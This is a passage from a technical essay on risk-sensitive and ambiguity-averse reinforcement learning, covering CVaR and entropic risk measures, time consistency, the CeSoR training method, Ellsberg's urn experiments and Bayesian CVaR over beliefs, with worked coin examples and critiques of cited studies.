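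| Game | Largest predicted trade-offs that the restarts refuted | Trade-offs confirmed | Safer action chosen from the learned distribution | Safer action chosen from the average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 84% | 0 of 245 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 84% | 0 of 245 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 66% | 0 of 245 | 52% | 48% |

The restarts contradicted 79% of the network's largest predictions. After Prasad shuffled the predictions among the states, they contradicted 81%, so the network matched its predictions to states no better than chance. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the network still predicted a trade-off.

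The same algorithm, QR-DQN, can learn spread accurately when the input makes it easy to predict. In one test environment, the agent chose at each of ten steps between a sure 0.5 and a fair gamble with the same average, and its observation showed the size of every gamble. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, and predicted and true sizes had a correlation of 0.92.

Prasad concludes that the learned spread in the MinAtar games contains no usable information about the true risk. This overstates his results, since the learned distribution was a much better guide than the average in Breakout. The near-zero correlations he found in these games are also weak evidence, because the true trade-offs were so small that even a fairly accurate network could have produced them. The false alarms are stronger evidence, as are the choices in Seaquest, where using the learned distribution was worse than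 ignoring it. Both findings come from a single-author preprint on small games.

The false trade-offs don't fit neatly into either kind of uncertainty. They can't come from chance in the environment, because the restarts would have shown it. More training didn't remove them either. In Breakout, the refuted share was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Training runs with different random seeds produced different false trade-offs, so much of this spread would appear as epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble. Averaging five networks lowered the refuted share from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest.

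## Policies trained to be sensitive to risk

An agent trained only to maximise average return can still become cautious, either through early bad luck or because a loss would end the episode. Developers can also train for caution deliberately. Some alter the training environment, but most replace the average return in the objective with a risk measure, a formula that turns a distribution of returns into one number. This number is calculated from the distribution alone, so it doesn't distinguish spread due to chance from spread due to ignorance.

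### Three risk measures

Mean-variance subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The entropic measure passes each return through an exponential, which gives bad returns extra weight, and then converts the result back to the scale of returns:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big]$$

In both formulas, a larger $\beta$ means more caution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it is the average return in the worst 5% of episodes.

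The table applies these measures to one toss of the known coin, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each value is also the guaranteed reward the agent would accept in place of the toss.

| Measure | Value of one toss |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 |
| Mean-variance, $\beta = 1$ | 0.25 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 1$ | 0.380 |
| CVaR, worst 75% | 0.333 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0 |

The worst half of the tosses are all tails, so their average is 0. The worst 75% also include half of the heads, so their average is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3.

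Mean-variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. With $\beta = 1$, it gives an even chance of 0 or 10 a score of 5 − 25 = −20, so the agent prefers a sure 0 even though the gamble never pays less. This can't happen with the entropic measure or CVaR. However, CVaR ignores everything above its cut-off. Taken over the worst half of outcomes, it gives a coin that pays a million on heads and nothing on tails a score of 0, the same as the known coin.

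### Whole returns and single steps

A developer can apply a risk measure $\rho$ once, to the return of the whole episode, or nest it step by step. The nested version starts at the end. It applies $\rho$ to the last reward, treats the result as the value of the state before it, adds the previous reward and applies $\rho$ again:

$$\rho\big(r_0 + \rho\big(r_1 + \rho(r_2 + \dots)\big)\big)$$

Nesting makes no difference to the plain average, but it can change CVaR a great deal. Over ten tosses of the known coin, the worst half of episodes average 3.77 heads. Nested CVaR over the worst half values each toss at 0, and so all ten at 0, because it leaves out how good and bad luck on separate tosses partly cancel. An agent trained on it would prefer a sure 0.1 per step, or 1 in total, although ten tosses earn 1 or less in only about 1% of episodes.

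Whole-return measures also ignore when rewards arrive. Suppose a trader gains 1 on one day and loses 1 on another, in random order. The total is always 0, so its variance is zero, but a bank that has to finance the losses may care about the order. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, propose penalising how far each reward deviates from its own expected value at that step. Payments fixed in advance at 0 today and 2 tomorrow then carry no penalty, whereas an earlier measure, which compares every reward with one common average, would penalise them. However, the new measure can miss risk that comes from a random episode length. An agent that earns exactly 1 per step until a random stop incurs no penalty, although its return can vary widely.

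### Plans that change halfway

Suppose a first coin toss adds either 10 or 0 to an agent's return. If it adds 10, the agent can then take a sure 1 or an even chance of 0 or 3. The agent's objective is CVaR over the worst half of returns.

At the start, the later choice doesn't matter, because the worst half of episodes are those in which the first toss added 0, and both plans then score 0. If the agent breaks the tie by average score, it plans to take the gamble, which is worth 1.5 on average. Once it has received the 10, it evaluates the remaining choice afresh. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes give 0, so the agent now prefers the sure 1 and drops its plan.

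The agent's choice can also reverse without a tie. With CVaR over the worst 80% of outcomes, the plan to take the sure 1 scores 4.125 at the start and the plan to gamble scores 3.94. Once the agent has received the 10, the gamble scores 1.125 and the sure 1 scores 1, so the agent gambles after planning to take the sure 1. Mean-variance with $\beta = 0.1$ produces the same reversal.

The reversal happens because the tail of the whole episode differs from the tail of what remains. From the start, the worst 80% of episodes include all those that begin with 0, which are 50% of the total, and another 30% of the total that begin with 10. That 30% is the worst 60% of the episodes that begin with 10, so to carry out its plan, the agent would have to switch from 80% to 60% after the 10.

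Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, give the formal condition for time consistency. If two policies earn the same reward now, and a time-consistent measure ranks the first at least as high as the second in every situation that can follow, it must also rank the first at least as high now. In the example, CVaR over the worst 80% violates this condition, but CVaR over the worst half does not, because the tie-break causes the change of plan there.

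Time-consistent measures must have the nested form, provided that they meet three mild requirements: zero rewards have a value of zero, higher rewards never lower the value, and a reward known for certain adds exactly its own amount. The plain average and the entropic measure qualify even when applied to the whole return, because they equal their own nested versions. For the entropic measure, a 10 already received multiplies every $e^{-\beta G}$ by the same factor, so it can't affect the comparison of later options. (With discounting, the agent has to know which step it is on, because later rewards are smaller and it should be less cautious about them.)

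An agent that follows any other whole-return measure needs to remember more than the current state. For CVaR, one extra number is enough. The measure can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \Big\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, y - G)\big] \Big\}$$

where the best $y$ is the return at the cut-off. Once $y$ is fixed, the agent only has to keep its average shortfall below $y$ as small as possible. For the worst 80%, the best target is 11. After receiving the 10, the agent still needs 1. The sure payment supplies it, while the gamble falls short by 0.5 on average, so an agent that tracks its remaining target sticks to the plan. For mean-variance, the agent needs the running total. Cacciamani and colleagues point out that its best policies also maximise the average of $G - \beta' G^2$ for some $\beta'$, and the effect of a further reward on that quantity depends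 on what the agent has already earned.

Time consistency isn't always desirable. Cacciamani and colleagues argue that the starting point deserves special status in budgeting, because that is when people make the plan. A firm that sets its risk limits for a year may want its trading agent to keep to them in June, even if a plan made in June would be different. An agent that has no memory of its target is better off with a time-consistent measure, though nested CVaR may make it far more cautious over long episodes than its developers intended.

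### Blindness to success

The standard policy-gradient method for training a policy on whole-return CVaR runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction of them. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* how this can prevent the agent from learning a safe strategy that it already uses in some episodes. If $q$ is the return at the cut-off, an episode with a lower return $R$ gets the negative weight $R - q$, so the update makes the actions in that episode less probable. Episodes above the cut-off contribute nothing, so a strategy that always succeeds gets no direct reinforcement. The researchers call this "blindness to success".

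Training can even stop altogether. Suppose the objective is CVaR over the worst 5%, and a quarter of all episodes end with the same lowest return. Every episode in the worst 5% then has $R = q$, all the weights are zero, and the policy stays as it was for the next batch. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a share $b > \alpha$ of episodes have this lowest return, the probability of escaping within $n$ updates, each based on $N$ episodes, is at most

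$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}$$

With $N = 400$, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because they give a more accurate estimate of the cut-off.

The main test was the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points per crossing, so the short path is best on average. But in the worst 5% of crossings the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the longer path around the zone has the better CVaR.

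Ordinary risk-neutral training found the short path, and the standard CVaR method never learned the long one. During CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to 50% of the episodes in a batch, but the update ignored these episodes because none was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and all scored −32. Staying away from the target has a better CVaR than taking the short path, so training could get stuck on that behavior.

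The remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a soft risk level, which starts training on the whole batch of episodes, as in risk-neutral learning, and gradually narrows it to the worst 5% over the first 80% of the updates. This lets the agent learn from its successes. The second is a sampler that makes harsh conditions, such as a guard that imposes a large penalty, more frequent in training and gives those episodes less weight to compensate. With both parts, the agent learned the long path. With only the soft risk level, it learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it still failed to learn from its successes.

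If the weights compensated exactly for the sampler, the average update would be the same as with the soft risk level alone, and the sampler would only reduce the update's variance. It therefore isn't obvious why the sampler should keep the agent cautious. Some of the caution may come from the limits on the weights. Greenberg and colleagues restrict them to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable, which can leave the guards with the largest penalties over-represented.

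CeSoR also did better in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car, with CVaR over the worst 1% as the objective. It cut the cost in those episodes by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents of the risk-neutral agent. The standard CVaR method did worse than risk-neutral training even by its own measure. In a third test, on allocating servers, the standard method simply kept eight running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more at peak load. All of this requires a developer who can control the training conditions, usually in a simulator. (Greenberg and colleagues call the environment's conditions "epistemic" and the agent's actions "aleatoric". By the definitions used so far, a guard who appears at random in 20% of episodes is a source of irreducible uncertainty.)

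### Nested risk from two samples

A nested risk measure does not require a batch of whole episodes, but it is hard to estimate. The agent normally observes only one next state at each step, and the CVaR of a single observation is the observation itself. Averaging these values over many steps therefore gives the mean, which does not account for risk.

Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid this problem with mini-batch measures. Their method draws $N$ possible next states from the same state and action and takes the worst value among them. The measure is the average of this worst value over many draws. For the known coin with $N = 2$, the worse of two tosses is 1 only if both land heads, so the measure is 1/4. With $N = 3$ it is 1/8, and it approaches the worst case as $N$ grows. Each pair of samples gives an unbiased estimate of the measure for $N = 2$, but drawing the pair requires a simulator that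 can return to the same state.

They also prove an upper limit on regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. For $N \geq 2$, the limit grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as in the risk-neutral case, but it is also proportional to $N^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With two samples and ten steps, this factor is 512. The actual regret may be lower, but Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a proof for the entropic measure that exponential growth with the number of steps can't be avoided in general.

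Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, used the method to train a neural network for a simulated underwater robot. The robot collects information at some points and must deliver it at others, and it may be destroyed at any step. The table compares results in 300 new environments after training with one or two sampled next states. The semideviation is the average amount by which losses exceed their mean, where losses below the mean contribute zero.

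| Chance of destruction per step | Mean reward, $N=1$ | Mean reward, $N=2$ | Semideviation, $N=1$ | Semideviation, $N=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 229.3 | 220.0 | 742.4 | 719.1 |
| 5% | 127.2 | 129.4 | 211.1 | 186.2 |
| 10% | 38.0 | 51.7 | 122.3 | 111.7 |

The cautious robot earned less reward when nothing went wrong. It avoided long journeys with a large load and delivered at the nearest point instead. When robots could be destroyed, the cautious robot did better on both measures, even though its training had never simulated destruction and had only discounted later rewards to allow for it.

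Patel and Ruszczyński explain that many nested measures, including CVaR and the mini-batch ones, are mathematically equivalent to a worst case over a set of transition probabilities near the assumed ones. Training an agent on such a measure therefore also prepares it for a simulator whose transition probabilities are somewhat wrong.

Their numbers are weaker evidence than the theory. A semideviation of 112 implies a standard deviation of at least 223, so a mean over 300 environments has a standard error of at least about 13, while the gain at a 10% chance of destruction is 13.6. Testing both policies in the same environments should cancel some of this noise, but the table has no error bars. The measure is also not fully nested here, because the robot chooses a destination and then travels several steps. As Patel and Ruszczyński note, applying the measure once to several steps isn't the same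 as nesting it. For two tosses of the known coin with $N = 2$, applying it once gives 0.625 and nesting it gives 0.5.

Nested CVaR is also difficult because the agent has to learn the cut-off $y$ for every state and action along with the values. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, show how errors in the cut-off can grow. For CVaR over the worst 20%, a sampled loss $x$ above the cut-off produces the learning target $5x - 4y$. If the estimate of $y$ is too low by 1, the target is too high by 4, and later updates spread the error to other states. Their method adjusts step sizes and the allocation of samples during training. Over 20 training runs with the same number of samples, it reduced the average mismatch between the learned values and those implied by the nested formula from 1.22 to 0.19.

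Wu and colleagues tested the resulting policy on 918 days of Bitcoin prices. It returned 23.6%, against 35.4% for holding Bitcoin, but its largest fall from a peak was 6.5% instead of 52.2%. Much of this safety appears to come from small positions. Holding a constant fifth of the full amount gave almost the same volatility (9.59% a year against 9.57%) and nearly the same average loss on bad days. But the learned policy earned about twice as much as that constant position, with about half the largest fall, so it gained something from choosing when to bet on a rise and when to bet on a drop. The test used a single asset with 27 market states, and they have no proof that the adjusted method converges.

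### Pessimistic critics

Some agents become risk-averse because their training corrects for overestimated values. The usual correction trains two critics (networks that estimate values) and takes the lower estimate. This penalises disagreement between the critics, which roughly reflects reducible uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* needs only one critic, and its penalty is $\beta$ times the spread that the critic predicts for its learning target one step ahead. In the example described earlier, this penalty led agents to go around a danger zone.

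On nine control tasks with five training runs each, this method had the best score on four. It beat a version of itself with two critics and no spread penalty on eight. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the reported scores use the best $\beta$ and regularisation settings for each task. The right amount of pessimism also varied widely:

| Task | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
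|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,132 | 2,643 | 3,364 |
| Lunar Lander, with wind and turbulence | 266 | 157 | −78 |

Hopper's physics is not random, so the spread must come largely from the agent's own changing policy and from critic errors. The paper counts this variability as aleatoric, although it isn't a hazard in the environment and much of it should disappear once the policy stops changing. Lunar Lander has real randomness, and the same penalty did harm there. So a high score for an agent trained with a pessimistic critic isn't evidence that the agent has learned to avoid risky outcomes.

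### Ignorance penalised as chance

Risk-sensitive policies can penalise reducible as well as irreducible uncertainty, although the word "risk" suggests only the latter. If a coin of known bias and a coin of unknown bias have the same expected probability of heads, their predictive distributions for one toss are identical, so every risk measure gives them the same score. The scores differ if the agent commits to two tosses of the same coin.

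For the known coin, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its variance is 1/2. For the unknown coin, the three totals are equally likely, and the variance is 2/3.

| Measure of the two-toss total | Known coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-variance, $\beta = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 1$ | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.5 | 0.333 |

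All three risk measures score the unknown coin lower, even though it has less irreducible variance (1/3, against 1/2 for the known coin). Its remaining variance, also 1/3, comes from not knowing the coin's bias, and the measures penalise that ignorance as if it were chance. If each episode used a new coin, more training would not change the scores, because the bias would vary between episodes just as the tosses do.

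Whether a nested measure does the same depends on the agent's memory. With the mini-batch measure and $N = 2$, two tosses of the known coin are worth 1/2. If the agent remembers the first toss of the unknown coin, it expects heads on the second with probability 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail, and the nested measure values the two tosses at 4/9. If the agent forgets the first toss, it assigns heads a probability of 1/2 each time and values the unknown coin the same as the known one.

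Under the equivalence Patel and Ruszczyński use, an agent with this measure values one toss of the known coin exactly as a risk-neutral agent would value a toss of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. An observer therefore couldn't tell from this valuation alone whether the agent is averse to risk or doubts the stated odds.

If the agent must commit to both tosses, treating the two sources of spread alike is reasonable, since a bad total is equally bad whether bad luck or a biased coin caused it. Treating them alike does harm when the agent could learn from the first toss. In the earlier problem with two choices, trying the unknown coin first has the higher average return (13/12 against 1), but its return has a variance of 0.45. A mean-variance agent with $\beta$ above about 0.18 therefore takes the sure payment both times and never finds out whether the coin was good. UA-DQN's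 separate noise penalty was meant to avoid this problem, but it depends on the agent estimating the two uncertainties separately.

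## Known odds and unknown odds

An ordinary risk measure gives one toss of the known coin and one toss of the unknown coin the same score. Most people would rather bet on the coin whose odds they know, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Researchers have trained agents to behave in a similar way, but those agents were reacting to unfamiliar inputs, which is only one way for odds to be unknown. A separate Bayesian method penalises uncertainty about the odds directly, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns them.

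### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) asked people to imagine two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A person bets on a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if it matches. Most people didn't mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn whichever colour it was. No single estimate of the unknown ratio explains this, because someone who thinks red is unlikely in the unknown urn should be glad to bet on black there.

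His second example uses a single urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The table shows what each bet pays.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer A to B and D to C. If they act on probabilities, the choice of A implies

$$p_{\text{red}} > p_{\text{black}}$$

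and the choice of D implies

$$p_{\text{black}} + p_{\text{yellow}} > p_{\text{red}} + p_{\text{yellow}}$$

so black would have to be both less likely and more likely than red. Risk aversion doesn't help, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing and the only thing left to compare is the chance of winning.

These choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The two pairs differ only in their shared payoff on yellow, which is nothing for A and B and $100 for C and D.

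Ellsberg relied on informal questioning, but *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) surveys later experiments that found the same pattern, including among managers and actuaries. The preference for known odds weakens when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two. It can also reverse when the chance of winning is small. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer an urn with ten colours in unknown proportions to one with a known 10% chance of winning, since the unknown chance might be much higher. Several experiments found similar reversals.

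### The worst of several priors

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that someone with too little information to settle on one prior considers a whole set of them, $C$, and values each option by the worst:

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[\text{payoff of } a]$$

If $C$ allows any split of the 60 balls, this rule values A at a 1/3 chance of winning and B at 0, because there might be no black balls. It values C at 1/3, because there might be no yellow ones, and D at 2/3. The rule therefore ranks A above B and D above C, which matches the usual choices. No single prior can produce both rankings, but this rule can because it uses a different prior for B than for C.

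Data should narrow the set and so reduce the caution. Ellsberg reported that this happens slowly in people. After seeing two red and two black balls drawn from the unknown urn, people were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it but would still pay much less for that bet than for one on the 50–50 urn.

Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 0 or draw from a box of marbles whose payoffs it doesn't know. An ambiguity-averse agent takes the 0, but so does a risk-averse agent with a single prior centred on 0. The two agents behave differently when the box is known to hold five marbles worth +1 and five worth −1. The risk-averse agent still takes the 0, while an agent averse only to ambiguity is indifferent.

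### Whether the preference is rational

Howard Raiffa gave what became the standard argument against these choices. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C should also prefer a coin flip between A and D to a coin flip between B and C. But whichever ball is drawn, exactly one of the two bets in each flip wins, so both flips give a 50% chance of $100 and there is no reason to prefer either.

The argument assumes that preferring each part means preferring the coin flip. A defender of the worst-case rule can reject this premise because B and C hedge each other. Under the rule, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1/3, but a coin flip between them is worth 1/2 because it removes the ambiguity. But the hedge disappears once the coin has landed and the person has either B or C. The hedge is also available only to someone who can choose what to bet on. Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour in advance, so people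 could not flip a coin to choose it.

The worst-case rule can also keep an agent from learning. In the earlier problem with two choices, an agent that allows for every possible bias values any plan that starts with the unknown coin at no more than 1/2, because the coin might have two tails. It therefore chooses the sure total of 1 and, like the mean-variance agent, never finds out whether the coin is good.

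The case in favour rests on the premise that an agent shouldn't act confidently on a made-up prior. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, repeat an example from the economics literature that asks whether Cydophines are also Abordites. A person who has never met either word can answer "50%", but has no evidence for that number. Ellsberg argued that a probability expresses which outcome the evidence favours, but not the weight of that evidence. He also found that many careful people, including Savage, kept their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms.

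This persistence shows that the choices aren't careless, but they could still be wrong. The worst-case rule doesn't fully avoid the problem of made-up priors, because someone has to choose which priors to include in the set. If the set is too wide, the agent refuses almost everything. The rule is easier to defend for a single irreversible decision than for an agent that will make many choices and could learn from the early ones.

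### Tilting the odds in training

Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted agents to learn attitudes to risk and ambiguity from experience. They started with meta-training, which tends to produce Bayes-optimal agents that are neutral towards both. They kept the usual objective of a high average return but changed what happened to the agent during training.

To produce an attitude to risk, they made the environment respond to the agent's own value estimates. Suppose an action leads to outcome $o$ with true probability $T(o)$, and the agent currently values that outcome at $V(o)$. The training environment instead uses the probability

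$$\rho(o) = \frac{T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_o T(o)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

With a negative $\beta$, outcomes the agent dislikes happen too often, and with a positive $\beta$, outcomes it likes do. The agent learns the plain average of what it experiences:

$$Q(\beta) = \sum_o \rho(o)\,V(o) = \frac{Z'(\beta)}{Z(\beta)}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is the true mean. Its slope is

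$$Q'(\beta) = \frac{Z''(\beta)}{Z(\beta)} - \left(\frac{Z'(\beta)}{Z(\beta)}\right)^2$$

which is the average of $V^2$ minus the square of the average of $V$, or in other words the variance under the tilted odds. At $\beta = 0$ it is the variance under the true odds, so for small $\beta$

$$Q(\beta) \approx \mathbb{E}[V] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$$

For one toss of the known coin with $\beta = -1$, heads comes up 26.9% of the time in training, so the learned value is 0.269, close to the approximation's 0.25. The two values differ more when the stakes are larger. For the even chance of 0 or 10, which had a mean-variance value of −20, the learned value stays just above 0, because tilting the probabilities cannot make the average lower than the worst outcome. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the learned value as very similar to the entropic risk measure, but for small $\beta$ that measure subtracts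 only half as much variance.

This method in effect produces a risk-neutral agent that has learned to expect bad outcomes more often than the stated odds imply. It directly implements the equivalence between risk aversion and distrust of those odds.

### Urns with stated and unstated contents

The main experiments used two urns of ten marbles each. White marbles gave a reward of 0, green ones +1 and red ones −1. During training, all the marbles in the left urn had the same colour, while the right urn held a random mixture. In the tests, the left urn held only white marbles, and the researchers tried all 66 possible combinations of colours in the right one. They trained five agents per setting and showed each agent every combination in 100 different orderings, because a network's choice can depend on the order of the marbles. This gave 33,000 choices per setting.

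To tilt the odds, the environment drew ten candidate outcomes from the true odds and then picked one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V}$. In pilot runs, picking the better or worse of two candidates had made the agents too extreme. With an exact tilt at $\beta = -1$, an agent should prefer the mixed urn to the white one only if green marbles outnumber red ones by more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, to 1. Of the 66 possible contents of the mixed urn, 12 meet this condition, whereas a risk-neutral agent would prefer the mixed urn for 30. The agents trained with $\beta = -1$ did choose the white urn most of the time, and agents with a higher $\beta$ were more willing to gamble, especially on urns with widely varying payoffs.

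Agents trained with $\beta = 0$ faced untilted odds and became nearly, but not fully, risk-neutral. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspected that this was due to random training updates or to value learning's tendency to overestimate, but did not investigate further. A developer measuring the effect of a tilt should therefore compare the agent with others trained at $\beta = 0$, because ordinary training may itself produce some attitude to risk.

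In a second experiment, the agents could not see the urns' contents and had to learn them over 20 draws. Agents with $\beta$ at or below zero always began with the certain urn. One draw from that urn reveals all ten marbles, so this choice isn't evidence of caution. Choices settled after about eight steps, and agents with higher $\beta$ gambled more, as before.

Tilted training teaches an agent that sees an urn's contents to discount the odds they imply. If the agent has to infer the odds from draws, the same training may instead teach it to expect worse urns. Untilted draws should gradually correct that expectation, but the correction stops if the agent abandons the mixed urn too early, as in the hot stove effect.

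### Learning from blue marbles how to treat yellow ones

For ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on urns with white, green and red marbles, and then froze it. Another network, the top policy, made the choices. It received the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's 20 value estimates for each urn, along with its own memory and its previous action and reward, but had no access to the marbles.

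The top policy's training also included blue marbles, which the ensemble had never seen. The reward for a blue marble was −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version of the experiment. In the tests, the researchers replaced the blue marbles with yellow ones, which were new to both layers.

The ensemble's disagreement grew with the number of yellow marbles, while its mean still reflected the balance of green and red. When blue had given a reward of −1, the top policy chose the certain urn more often as the number of yellow marbles rose. When blue had given a positive reward, it chose the urn with yellow marbles more often. The 20-draw version showed the same pattern after an initial draw from the certain urn.

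The last experiment placed 20 marbles in a room with 64 accessible tiles. The agent could see two tiles in each direction and had 80 steps to collect marbles. The ensemble had been trained on green and red marbles, the top policy had also been trained on blue ones worth +1 or −1, and the test added gray ones. Over 200 random layouts, the agent with good experiences of blue marbles picked up more gray ones than the agent with bad experiences. The agent with bad experiences also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding both red and gray ones made the green ones harder to reach.

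### Missing knowledge or disagreement

The urn tests don't establish ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense, because an agent with one fixed belief, that unfamiliar marbles pay −1, would also avoid the yellow ones. To rule this out, experimenters would have to offer the agent a bet on yellow marbles and the opposite bet, and see whether it refuses both. Grau-Moya and colleagues use this kind of reversal to explain why a single prior can't account for people's choices, but their experiments don't include it.

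The top policy's caution also comes from what it learned to predict, not from assuming the worst case. Disagreement within the ensemble came with losses in training, so a policy that maximises average return learned to avoid it. This makes the policy's attitude to disagreement easy for developers to set, but the training examples must be representative. If some unfamiliar things are valuable and others are dangerous, the policy learns an average response to all of them. The researchers suggest letting the policy see the situation as well as the disagreement, though they warn that it might then ignore the ensemble and fail on anything truly new.

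Disagreement within the ensemble reflects difference from its training data rather than missing knowledge. If developers trained the ensemble on many coins of unknown bias, all 20 networks would agree on the value of an untested coin, just as they would for a fair one. Ellsberg's unknown urn would likewise stop counting as ambiguous once urns like it were part of training.

Even that detection depends on the networks' random starting weights. The input that signals a yellow marble was always zero during training, so ordinary gradient updates would leave the weights attached to it at their starting values. Those values differ between networks, so the networks' predictions differ too. If the developers had added a common penalty that shrinks unused weights towards zero, the yellow input might have had little effect on any of the 20 networks, and their predictions might have matched.

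The spread of an ensemble's predictions doesn't reveal an error that all its networks share. Suppose green marbles give a reward of −1 at test time instead of +1. All 20 networks still predict +1, so the top policy receives a high mean and a small spread, and chooses the urn. It could learn from the losses in the 20-draw version, but when it has only one choice, its inputs don't show that the reward has changed.

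The room experiment is weaker evidence that disagreement was responsible. There the top policy received all the individual value estimates, which can reveal what the agent is looking at. Grau-Moya and colleagues had compressed the estimates in the urn experiments to prevent this. They also report that the top policy in the room experiment treated unusual mean values as a sign of ambiguity.

### Caution that fades with data

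A Bayesian agent can penalise unknown odds without an ensemble by applying a risk measure to its beliefs. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with CVaR. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown properties of the environment. For each plausible $\theta$, the agent works out the average return of an action, and it then averages over the worst fraction of these possibilities:

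$$V(s) = \max_a\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\theta\big(r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[V(s') \mid s,a]\big)$$

The agent considers only the average outcome within each possible environment, so it is risk-neutral when it knows the odds. The table compares this approach with ordinary CVaR for one toss of each coin, using the worst half in both cases.

| Coin | CVaR over outcomes | CVaR over beliefs |
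|---|---|---|
| Known | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unknown, untested | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unknown, after 49 heads in 98 tosses | 0 | 0.46 |

The same calculation reproduces Ellsberg's three-colour choices. If every split of the 60 balls is equally likely, A is worth a 1/3 chance of winning, B about 1/6, C about 1/2 and D 2/3. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that one prior cannot explain ambiguity aversion, but this is therefore true only of an agent that averages over its prior, not of one that gives more weight to the bad possibilities. People may do something similar. In an experiment by Yoram Halevy that Machina and Siniscalchi describe, people who treated a two-stage lottery with known odds like the equivalent one-stage lottery were typically also neutral towards ambiguity.

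Wang and Zhou prove that, for a fixed policy, the average underestimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the amount of data. For a nearly fair coin and the worst half of beliefs, the underestimate is about $0.4/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many tosses halve it. The proof requires data on each state to keep growing with the total, which may not happen if a cautious agent avoids some states.

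Their algorithm still explores somewhat because it samples possible environments from its beliefs. For the worst half, it draws two environments and uses the lower value, and for the worst tenth, it draws ten and uses the lowest. With one draw, it becomes Thompson sampling. If the alternative to the untested coin is a sure 1/2, Thompson sampling tries the coin half the time, the two-draw version a quarter of the time, and the ten-draw version about once in a thousand rounds.

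In experiments on a ten-option problem, the versions that used the worst half and the worst fifth lost less reward than Thompson sampling, averaged over 200 runs. The version that used the worst tenth lost the least for about the first 50,000 rounds, but had lost the most by round 200,000.

Wang and Zhou also used Frozen Lake, a game on a 4 × 4 grid in which a player on slippery ice tries to reach a goal without falling into holes. They varied the chance of climbing out of a hole on each attempt and ran each setting 500 times. When this chance was 10%, the most cautious version, which used the worst 1% of beliefs, did best. When it was 60% or 80%, the version that used the worst 20% did best, partly because the player lost little by falling in and learned how easy it was to escape. The best level of caution therefore depended on the chance of escape, which the agent didn't yet know. The most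 cautious version also took 253 seconds to compute, compared with 10 for Thompson sampling.

The method assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers possible. This assumption fails if the agent considers only environments where the chance of slipping is constant, but the real ice gets steadily more slippery. More data will still narrow the agent's beliefs, so the agent will become less cautious even though its model is wrong.

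## Curiosity and noise that cannot be learned

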